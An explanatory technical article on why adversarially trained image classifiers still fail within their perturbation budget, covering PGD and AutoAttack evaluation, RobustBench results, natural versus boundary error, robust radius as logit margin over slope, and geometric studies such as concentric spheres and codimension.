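# Why adversarially trained models still have adversarial examples within their perturbation budget

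## What adversarial training aims at and how often it falls short

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A network that labels a picture "cat" may label it "dog" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training offers no defence. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to such attacks, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can alter them.

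Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. It attacks the network to produce altered images, then trains the network to classify them correctly. This helps a great deal, but for many images, a change no larger than those used in training still makes the network give the wrong answer.

### Budgets, scores and boundaries

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are two common ways to measure how much an attacker has changed an image. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

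The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. The ε-ball around an image is the set of all inputs within the budget. It is a true ball in ℓ2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε in ℓ∞.

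A robustness figure means very little without a norm and a budget, because each norm allows different changes to an image. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for the same images. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget would not allow.

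A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, at the unperturbed image. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two top-scoring classes tie, and the robust radius of an image is its distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. For a correctly labelled image, no attack within the budget can succeed if the robust radius exceeds ε, but if the radius is smaller than ε, an adversarial example exists whether or not any attack finds it.

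### The objective and the attack inside it

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, write the objective of adversarial training in its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

For each training image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the inner maximum picks the altered image $x_i'$ within the ε-ball on which the network $f_\theta$ has the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$. The loss grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The outer minimum then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average of these highest losses as small as possible. The subscript $p$ stands for the norm.

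Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack has to approximate it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. In the ℓ∞ norm it works like this:

1. Start from a random point inside the ε-ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign at each colour value shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
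3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back onto the ball: if a value now lies more than ε from where it began, set it to exactly ε away. Trim any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, and keep the final image.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because ℓ∞ limits each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single large step of this kind. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) evaluates networks with typical settings, using PGD runs of 20 and 100 steps, each step a tenth of the 8/255 budget. Twenty such steps add up to 2ε, enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

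Adversarial training runs a new attack on each batch of images, using the network's current weights. Stochastic gradient descent then updates those weights on the attacked images.

Adversarial training does not guarantee a robust radius of ε around any particular image. Gradient descent only approximately minimises the average adversarial loss, and even when that average is low, the network may still misclassify many perturbed images. The average also covers only the training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10), while the goal is robustness on images the network has never seen. With long training, robust accuracy can fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images, which is known as robust overfitting. PGD is also a local search, so it may stop at a point where the loss is low and miss a point with higher loss elsewhere in the same ball. The network then never trains on the missed point.

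### Measuring the shortfall

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation that the evaluation attack tries. It is an upper bound on the share labelled correctly under every allowed perturbation, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is. Some defences have looked strong because they made the gradients useless for guiding an attack, a fault known as gradient masking, even though the adversarial examples still existed.

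AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual remedy. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can report a good score by tuning the attack badly. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks. The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second is Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides the gap between two logits by the spread of the leading ones, so that scaling up the logits doesn't weaken the attack. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and needs no gradients, which makes it a check on gradient masking.

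The difference between attacks shows up even on a handful of images. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates it with 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained network labels 46 of them correctly without an attack, 29 under a plain PGD attack, and 26 under two of AutoAttack's components run one after the other. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. Across eleven classifiers from RobustBench's ImageNet collection, nearly all of them adversarially trained, robust accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack also reverses the order of one pair of classifiers, although the gap between them under AutoAttack is only 0.7 points, or seven images.

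AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples, so RobustBench has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model. MeanSparse, which adds a feature-thinning step to an already trained network, drops from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation while computing gradients. A network with an unusual activation function drops from 18.50% to 7.40%. To limit such cases, Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time.

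One entry, a small network trained for provable robustness, has an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64% and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so the AutoAttack estimate is at most 0.4 percentage points too high. Training for provable robustness reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images to only 44.73%.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). It is a very large convolutional network from a 2024 paper, trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual data. Its robust accuracy is nearly 30 points higher than the 44.04% of the network from the 2018 paper that introduced PGD training, but it still misclassifies roughly one test image in four under attack.

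ImageNet is harder, even with half the perturbation budget. The best entry in RobustBench's May 2026 model list, a large vision transformer, reaches 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher robust accuracy, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a billion images, but RobustBench's list does not include that model. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 62.12% for a MeanSparse transformer that RobustBench lists at 58.92%. The difference may be due to the stronger attacks that lowered MeanSparse models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two or three points.

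### Natural error and boundary error

A network can fail under attack in two different ways, and only one of them has to do with perturbations. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, rests on a split of the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly when unperturbed but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so some permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. Every image that fails belongs to exactly one of these groups, so boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

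Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small and widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. Averaged over three runs, it had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, which gives a natural error of 17.08 points and a boundary error of 36.18. Of the 10,000 test images, the network labels 8,292 correctly on average, and AutoAttack flips 3,618 of those, or about 44%. Under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, robust accuracy is 50.61% and the boundary error is 32.31 points, so PGD misses nearly four points of the boundary error that AutoAttack finds.

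The same subtraction works for the leaderboard models:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural error (points) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 5.22 | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-10, original PGD training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 12.86 | 43.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 of Wang and Liu | 82.92 | 46.74 | 17.08 | 36.18 |
| CIFAR-10, best on RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 | 6.32 | 19.97 |
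| ImageNet, best on RobustBench | 78.62 | 59.68 | 21.38 | 18.94 |

The boundary errors here are lower bounds because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. Boundary error fell by more than half from the 2018 network to the current CIFAR-10 leader, but natural error fell by about the same proportion, so boundary error makes up roughly three quarters of the robust error in both. On ImageNet, its share is a little under half.

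Adversarial training tends to raise natural error. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* finds that robust models average 9.48 points less clean accuracy than the median ordinary model, and 17.88 points less than the best one. This is a problem in itself, but the boundary error is more surprising, because it occurs on images the network already labels correctly, after long training on the same kind of perturbation.

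### Two accounts of the boundary error

The failure on those 3,618 images means that the decision boundary lies within 8/255 of them, and there are two accounts of how it came to lie there.

According to the first explanation, small perturbations to the images that fail still change the logits too much, so the region around each image where the prediction stays constant is too small. On this view, training is incomplete on the hard examples. Wang and Liu describe this as the consensus behind methods that give hard examples more weight, adjust their perturbation budgets or soften their labels.

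Their own explanation is the second one. The output changes little near the images whose predictions can be flipped, on average less than near the images whose predictions hold, but the decision boundary is so close that a small change is enough. If so, training the network to keep its output even more constant around those images would help little, because the output already varies little there.

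An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on how far the correct class leads the runner-up and how fast that lead shrinks as the perturbation grows. If the lead is 5 and an attack reduces it by 6, the prediction flips because the output changed a lot. If the lead is only 0.5, a reduction of 1 is enough to flip it. Robust accuracy records only that the prediction flipped in each case.

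## How the robust radius depends on logit margin and slope

The robust radius of an image is the size of the smallest change that flips the network's prediction. It is also the largest budget within which no change flips it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, put both descriptions into one definition:

$$r(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_p:\ \hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x)\}=\sup\{\epsilon:\ \hat y(x')=\hat y(x)\ \text{for all}\ \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon\}$$

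Here $\hat y(x)$ is the class the network predicts for the image $x$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The infimum (inf) is the largest lower bound on the sizes of perturbations that change the prediction, and the supremum (sup) is the smallest upper bound on the safe budgets.

The definition ignores the correct label, so a network can have a large radius around an image it misclassifies. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that proving the prediction stays constant near such an image guarantees only that the network stays wrong there. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *MACER* by setting the radius of a misclassified image to zero. Robust error is then the share of images with a radius below ε.

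Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, observe that only a classifier that gives the same answer for every input could have a large robust radius everywhere. A network that tells cats from dogs must have a decision boundary somewhere, and inputs right beside it have a radius close to zero. The aim is therefore to keep the boundary away from the images the network is likely to receive.

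### Small radius, near boundary

If a correctly classified image $x$ has a radius smaller than ε, some input $x'$ in its ε-ball has a different predicted class. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits starts above zero and ends at or below zero. Since logits vary continuously with the input, this difference must equal zero somewhere on the line. That point is on the decision boundary, because the correct class ties with another for the top score there. It is also inside the ε-ball, because the ball contains the whole line from its centre to any of its points.

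Conversely, if the boundary crosses the inside of the ε-ball, some inputs just beyond it have a different predicted class and are still within ε of $x$, so the radius is smaller than ε. The exceptions are a boundary that only touches the ball's surface and a tie between classes where the prediction never changes, but neither matters in practice.

"The region of constant prediction is too small" and "the decision boundary is too close" mean the same thing, so an experiment that records only predictions cannot support one over the other. Wang and Liu distinguish them using a second contour around the image, which marks a fixed amount of output change. If excessive output change causes the failures, this contour should be tighter around the images that fail, but they describe it as wider.

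The two accounts therefore differ only over why the radius is small, and that depends on the logits.

### The exact ratio for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, $f_j(x)=\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j$. The logit margin between the correct class $c$ and a rival class $j$ is $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this margin by $\langle w_c-w_j,\delta\rangle$, and the attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible.

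Hölder's inequality gives the limit. Among perturbations of size $r$ in the ℓp norm, the best one lowers the lead by exactly $r\,\|w_c-w_j\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The lead reaches zero when this reduction equals the original lead, and the first rival to catch up determines the radius:

$$r(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q}$$

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives this formula as the case where its general bound is exact.

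The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. An ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full budget, and the effects add up. Suppose the two classes' weights differ by 0.02 at each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing one value by 8/255 can lower the lead by about 0.0006, and changing all of them can lower it by 1.93. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this kind of addition to explain why high-dimensional inputs help the attacker.

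The denominator in the formula is the slope, the rate at which the lead falls in the worst direction. In the example, the slope is 61.44 per unit of perturbation, or about 0.24 per 1/255. If the runner-up class is the first whose logit reaches that of the predicted class, the numerator is the logit margin, and the radius is the margin divided by the slope.

A class other than the runner-up can catch up with the predicted class first. If the runner-up trails by 2 and gains 0.2 per 1/255, it draws level at 10/255, while a third class that trails by 3 but gains 0.5 per 1/255 draws level at 6/255. This can't be seen from the logit margin alone. Ngnawé and colleagues show that the runner-up always catches up first if all pairs of class weight vectors are equally far apart, since the distance to every rival's boundary then has the same denominator. They apply this to the last layer of a deep network,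 which is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. Under this condition, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary in feature space, but the attacker's budget applies to pixels.

### Three images at a budget of 8/255

In this example, one network labels three images correctly. We assume that for each image the runner-up class is the nearest rival and the margin falls at a constant rate as the perturbation grows. The output change is the fall in the margin, which equals the slope times 8.

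| Image | Logit margin | Slope per 1/255 | Output change at 8/255 | Margin left at 8/255 | Robust radius | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 12/255 | holds |
| B | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 6/255 | flips |
| C | 3.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 6/255 | flips |

B fails even though its output changes less than A's, because even that smaller change exceeds its margin. C has the same margin as A but fails because its slope is twice as steep.

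At A's slope, B's margin of 1.2 would give a radius of 4.8/255. B's gentler slope raises the radius to 6/255, but that is still smaller than the perturbation budget.

With its margin fixed at 1.2, B would have a radius beyond 8/255 at any slope below 0.15. But the margin may fall with the slope if training flattens the output around B by bringing the logits of the correct class and its rival closer together. If the margin and slope both fell by a quarter, B would have a margin of 0.9, a slope of 0.15 and the same radius as before. This would be consistent with Wang and Liu's view that making the output more constant around failing images would help little.

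### When the slope varies along the way

The logits of a deep network do not change at a constant rate. The robust radius still equals the margin divided by the slope exactly if "slope" means the average slope along the shortest path to the boundary, but computing that average requires knowing where the boundary is. The slope at the image itself, which is the dual norm of the margin's gradient, is much easier to compute. Dividing the margin by this slope gives a first-order estimate of the radius, which treats the network as linear all the way to the boundary.

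Hein and Andriushchenko replace the estimate with a guarantee. Write $m_j(x)$ for the correct class's lead over rival $j$, and $S_j(R)$ for the steepest slope of that lead anywhere in the ball of radius $R$ around the image. Then:

$$S_j(R)=\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla m_j(y)\|_q,\qquad r(x)\ \ge\ \max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{m_j(x)}{S_j(R)}\Big\}$$

The gradient $\nabla m_j(y)$ measures how fast the lead changes at the point $y$ as each input value changes. In a linear classifier, this gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference between the two classes' weights, so the guarantee becomes the exact formula.

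The proof follows the lead along a straight path from $x$ to a perturbed image. The total drop in the lead is the integral of the slope in the direction of travel. By Hölder's inequality, the lead cannot drop faster than the steepest slope in the ball, so the attacker must travel at least the lead at $x$ divided by that slope to bring the lead to zero. The calculation covers only slopes inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot extend past $R$. A larger $R$ raises this limit but may include steeper slopes, so the outer maximum is taken over $R$ to get the largest guaranteed radius.

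The numbers can differ widely, as in image A. Suppose its slope is 0.25 per 1/255 out to a distance of 8/255, then rises to 0.40 per 1/255.

- The first-order estimate uses only the slope at the image and remains 12/255.
- The true radius is 10.5/255. The margin falls by 2.0 over the first 8/255, and the remaining 1.0 takes another 2.5/255 at the steeper rate.
- The guarantee is 8/255. With $R$ at 8/255, the quotient is still 12/255, so $R$ sets the limit. Any larger ball includes the slope of 0.40, which lowers the quotient to 7.5/255.

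The first-order estimate is too high when the network gets steeper on the way to the boundary and too low when it levels off. It can also fail when the nearest boundary point is not in the direction indicated by the gradient at the image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) contains an extreme case in which a classifier's output jumps at the plane halfway between two training points from different classes. The output is flat around both points, so the first-order estimate of each radius is infinite, but the true radius is half the distance between the points.

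For the same example, a guarantee based on a single slope limit for the whole input space gives a radius of zero. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input, and the jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would look much like this, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, so they limit the slope only near the image. For networks with one hidden layer, their local limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

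Global limits on the slope still have the great advantage of needing little computation. Brau and colleagues explain how to build networks with a known limit $L$, so that one ordinary prediction also gives a guaranteed radius. In the ℓ2 norm, this radius is the logit margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, where the top logit falls while its rival rises. The guaranteed radius is smaller than the true radius wherever the score changes more slowly than $L$ permits. Brau and colleagues also describe the signed distance classifier, whose score equals the distance to the boundary, which makes the guarantee exact.

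Adversarial training does not provide an upper bound on the slope of the logit margin. Multiplying the slope bounds of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but usually one so large that the guaranteed radius is tiny. Finding the exact radius is generally computationally intractable for large networks, so researchers can only bracket it between a guaranteed lower bound and the size of the smallest successful attack they can find.

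A shared slope limit also cannot rank images by their true radius. Suppose the slope never exceeds 0.50 per 1/255, and A, B and C have their original constant slopes. The guaranteed radius is 6/255 for A, 2.4/255 for B and 6/255 for C. A and C have the same guaranteed radius, even though only A withstands the full budget. In a trained network, images with larger margins may still have larger radii, a property that Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency, but this has to be measured.

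### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit in a network by 2.5 doesn't change which logit is highest for any input, so all predictions, the decision boundary and every robust radius stay the same. But this scaling raises B's margin from 1.2 to 3.0 and its slope from 0.20 to 0.50, which are the same values as C's.

A margin is therefore small, or a slope steep, only relative to others in the same network. B counts as flat because A is steeper. After the rescaling, A has a margin of 7.5 and a slope of 0.625, so B is still flatter. Comparing B in the rescaled network with A in the original would give the opposite result, with B twice as steep as A.

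Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. *LiST* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. The logit margin is multiplied by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius does not change. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) similarly argues that stretching a network's internal representation by a factor $L$ enlarges distances within it, but converting the guaranteed radius back to pixels means dividing by $L$ again.

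Rescaling the logits changes the probabilities, and so changes the training loss. If only two classes have appreciable probability, a margin of 1.2 gives the top class 77%, and a margin of 3.0 gives it 95%. Training can therefore lower the loss on correctly classified inputs, attacked or not, by enlarging the logits without moving the decision boundary.

Comparisons of margins, slopes or output changes therefore need a common scale. Measurements on different images share a scale if they all use the same saved weights. To compare different networks, or early and late stages of training, one could divide each quantity by a typical margin measured with the same weights, or compare radii directly, since they are in pixel units. Squared measures need extra care, because multiplying the logits by 2.5 multiplies a mean squared output change by 6.25.

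Even within one network, which images resemble B and which resemble C depends on more than the boundary. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor that varies smoothly from input to input would leave every prediction and radius unchanged, but it would raise both the margin and the average slope for some images and lower both for others. The dispute is therefore about both the boundary's position and the scores that training produces on either side of it. The softmax gives those scores a shared meaning, because the logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities.

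### What each account predicts

The relevant comparison is between images that one network labels correctly and an attack flips, and images that the same network labels correctly and the attack fails to flip. Each account, taken alone, predicts a different contrast between these groups.

| Quantity, on a common scale | If the output changes too much | If the boundary is too close for other reasons |
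|---|---|---|
| Logit margin before the attack | similar | smaller |
| Slope | steeper | similar or gentler |
| Output change under attack | larger | similar or smaller |
| Robust radius | below ε | below ε |

An image flips at 8/255 when its margin is less than eight times its slope per 1/255. If margin and slope varied independently, the flipped images would therefore have both smaller margins and steeper slopes on average, so finding smaller margins among them would not settle the question. A gentler average slope among them would be more informative, because it can arise only if images with larger margins also tend to have steeper slopes.

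Output change also needs a careful definition, because the total movement of the logits can differ from the fall in the margin. If all ten CIFAR-10 logits rise by 1, the mean squared change is 1 but the margin doesn't change. If the top logit falls by 0.8, the runner-up rises by 0.8 and the others don't change, the mean squared change is only 0.128, but the margin falls by 1.6, which is enough to flip B. A small mean squared change therefore does not prove that the slope towards the boundary is gentle.

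Averages can also hide a mixture of causes. Suppose nine out of ten flipped images are like B and one is like C, while all unflipped images are like A. The average output change is 1.84 for flipped images and 2.0 for unflipped ones. This difference supports the close-boundary account, even though one failure in ten comes from a steep slope.

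## Problems in which the correct boundary is known

In an artificial problem, the researcher decides where each class lies and can therefore measure how far a network's decision boundary is from the correct one. This is not possible with photographs of cats and dogs, because nobody can write down the correct boundary between them. Studies of artificial problems have found several ways for a learned boundary to end up in the wrong place, some of which also affect adversarially trained networks.

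### Two spheres, one inside the other

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every input is a point on the surface of one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which one. A spherical boundary of radius 1.15 separates the classes perfectly and is 0.15 away from both in the ℓ2 norm.

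A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points without adversarial training, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack then started from points on the inner sphere and projected back onto the sphere after each step, so every point it visited still belonged to the inner class. It found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

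The boundary of this network has no simple formula, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the axes, its boundary is exactly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

where the $z_i$ are the rotated input coordinates and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the network's weights. This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, which crosses axis $i$ at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$. If $\alpha_i$ is above 1, the crossing is inside the inner sphere, and if it is below $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$, the crossing is outside the outer sphere. The network makes no errors on either sphere if and only if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 and 1.

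With an unlimited supply of new training points, the network found a perfect solution. With one million, it ended up with 325 of the 500 coefficients out of range but an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. (Elsewhere the paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ for what seems to be the same set-up. In both versions the boundary is wrong along most axes.)

Random points rarely reveal the problem because they spread their length over all the axes, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate on the inner sphere with a normal approximation:

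$$\text{error rate}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mu=\sum_i(\alpha_i-1),\qquad \sigma^2=2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so every coefficient is wrong. Then $\mu$ is −100, $\sigma$ is about 14, and the estimated error rate is below one in a trillion.

An attacker can still reach an error easily. A typical point on the inner sphere has half its squared length on each group of axes, which makes the sum in the boundary equation 0.8. If the attacker shifts the point until three quarters of its squared length is on the axes with coefficient 1.2, the sum reaches 1. That takes a rotation of 15 degrees, which is a straight-line distance of 0.26.

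Training can make a correct boundary wrong. Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with every coefficient in the range that gives a correct boundary, but after 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors. Training minimizes the average loss over points, and that average kept falling on test data while the loss at the worst points rose.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If the error rate on the inner sphere is $\mu(E)$, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most roughly

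$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With $n=500$, an error rate of one in a hundred gives a distance of 0.10, and one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near its equator, whichever point you choose as the pole. The errors stay farthest from the other points if they form a round cap at one pole, but even a cap with very little area extends almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures, and all came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

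On the spheres, the classifier fails because its boundary is in the wrong place. The limit depends only on which points the classifier gets wrong, so it is the same whether the logits change steeply or gently. More data eliminated the squaring network's errors, but the two-layer network still made errors after training on 50 million points.

The limit doesn't explain the failures of image networks. For the handwritten-digit images in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but is 6.59 away from an image on average. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so a network could be much more robust at that error rate. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues also note that adversarial training had already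 improved robustness on real images without reducing test error.

### Balls around training points and the tube around the data

The best boundary also depends on the attacker's norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the best ℓ∞ boundary between two concentric spheres passes very close to the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their construction puts this boundary 0.033 from the inner sphere in places, compared with 0.15 for the best ℓ2 boundary.

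Their main argument is about codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the surface that contains the data. A sphere in 500 dimensions has codimension 1, because the only directions at right angles to it are straight in and straight out. A flat sheet in the same space has codimension 498. Many researchers think photographs are more like the sheet, since realistic images can vary in far fewer ways than their thousands of pixel values allow. The dimpled manifold model, covered in a later section, is based on the same assumption.

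To withstand a budget of ε everywhere on the surface, a network has to be right throughout the tube, meaning all inputs within ε of the surface. Adversarial training covers only the ε-balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the two volumes for a surface $\mathcal M$ of dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $d$:

1. The balls around $N$ training points have at most $N$ times the volume of one $d$-dimensional ball, and less if they overlap.
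2. At each point of the surface, the directions at right angles to it form a $(d-k)$-dimensional ball of radius ε. If ε is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, its volume is at least the volume of that ball times the size of the surface.
3. Dividing the first volume by the second gives an upper limit on the share of the tube that the balls cover.

$$\frac{\text{volume of balls}}{\text{volume of tube}}\ \le\ \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{N\epsilon^k}{|\mathcal M|}$$

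Here $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions, and $|\mathcal M|$ is the size of the surface. For a fixed surface and number of training points, the share falls towards zero as the codimension grows, because $V_d$ becomes tiny compared with $V_{d-k}$.

For a flat two-dimensional sheet with training points on a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the upper limit is about $\pi/d$, which is 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The balls cover all of the data but miss almost all of the tube, because in high codimension nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, at a height of almost ε above the sheet. A ball of radius ε reaches that height only directly above its centre, and at 0.9ε it extends just 0.44ε to each side.

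Let $r$ be the distance from the data to the best boundary, and suppose training makes the network correct within $r$ of every training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the network is then correct throughout the tube if the training points are dense enough that every point on the surface has one within $r-\epsilon$. Any input in the tube is at most ε from the surface, so it is at most $r$ from a training point. With $r=1$ and ε = 0.5, for example, the condition is that every point on the surface has a training point within 0.5.

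The number of training points needed does not depend on $d$, but it grows exponentially with $k$, because halving the permitted distance multiplies the number by about $2^k$. The condition also requires training on balls larger than the evaluation budget. If the training and evaluation budgets are equal, as they usually are, the permitted distance is zero, and no finite training set can guarantee the right answer throughout the tube.

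Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training on two parallel square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. The best boundary is the plane midway between the sheets. They trained networks with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1 on 450 grid points, then tested them at the centres of the grid squares, the points on the sheets farthest from the training data. Attacks succeeded at budgets below 1, and the budget needed shrank as the dimension of the space rose. Training on 1,682 and then 6,498 points improved robustness, but the networks still did worse than a nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 points, which copies the label of the closest training point.

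The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, because its boundary is exactly the midway plane if both sheets have matching grids, as the description suggests. On MNIST, however, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it.

In this account, the boundary is in the wrong place because a finite training set leaves most of the tube unconstrained. The network can still be right in the unconstrained parts. A network with 50% robust accuracy on test images gives the right answer in many balls it never trained on, so it must generalise to some extent. The argument also uses the ℓ2 norm, and for photographs nobody knows the dimension of the surface or the distance $r$.

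### How too few samples tilt a linear boundary

A classifier trained on too little data can misplace the boundary even when the classifier is linear and the data do not lie on a thin surface. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The vector has length $\sqrt d$, as it would if each of its $d$ coordinates were 1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The best boundary is the plane through the origin perpendicular to θ.

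With a suitable constant in σ, a single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. To get 99% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the number of examples $n$ has to satisfy, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \lesssim\ n\ \lesssim\ \epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

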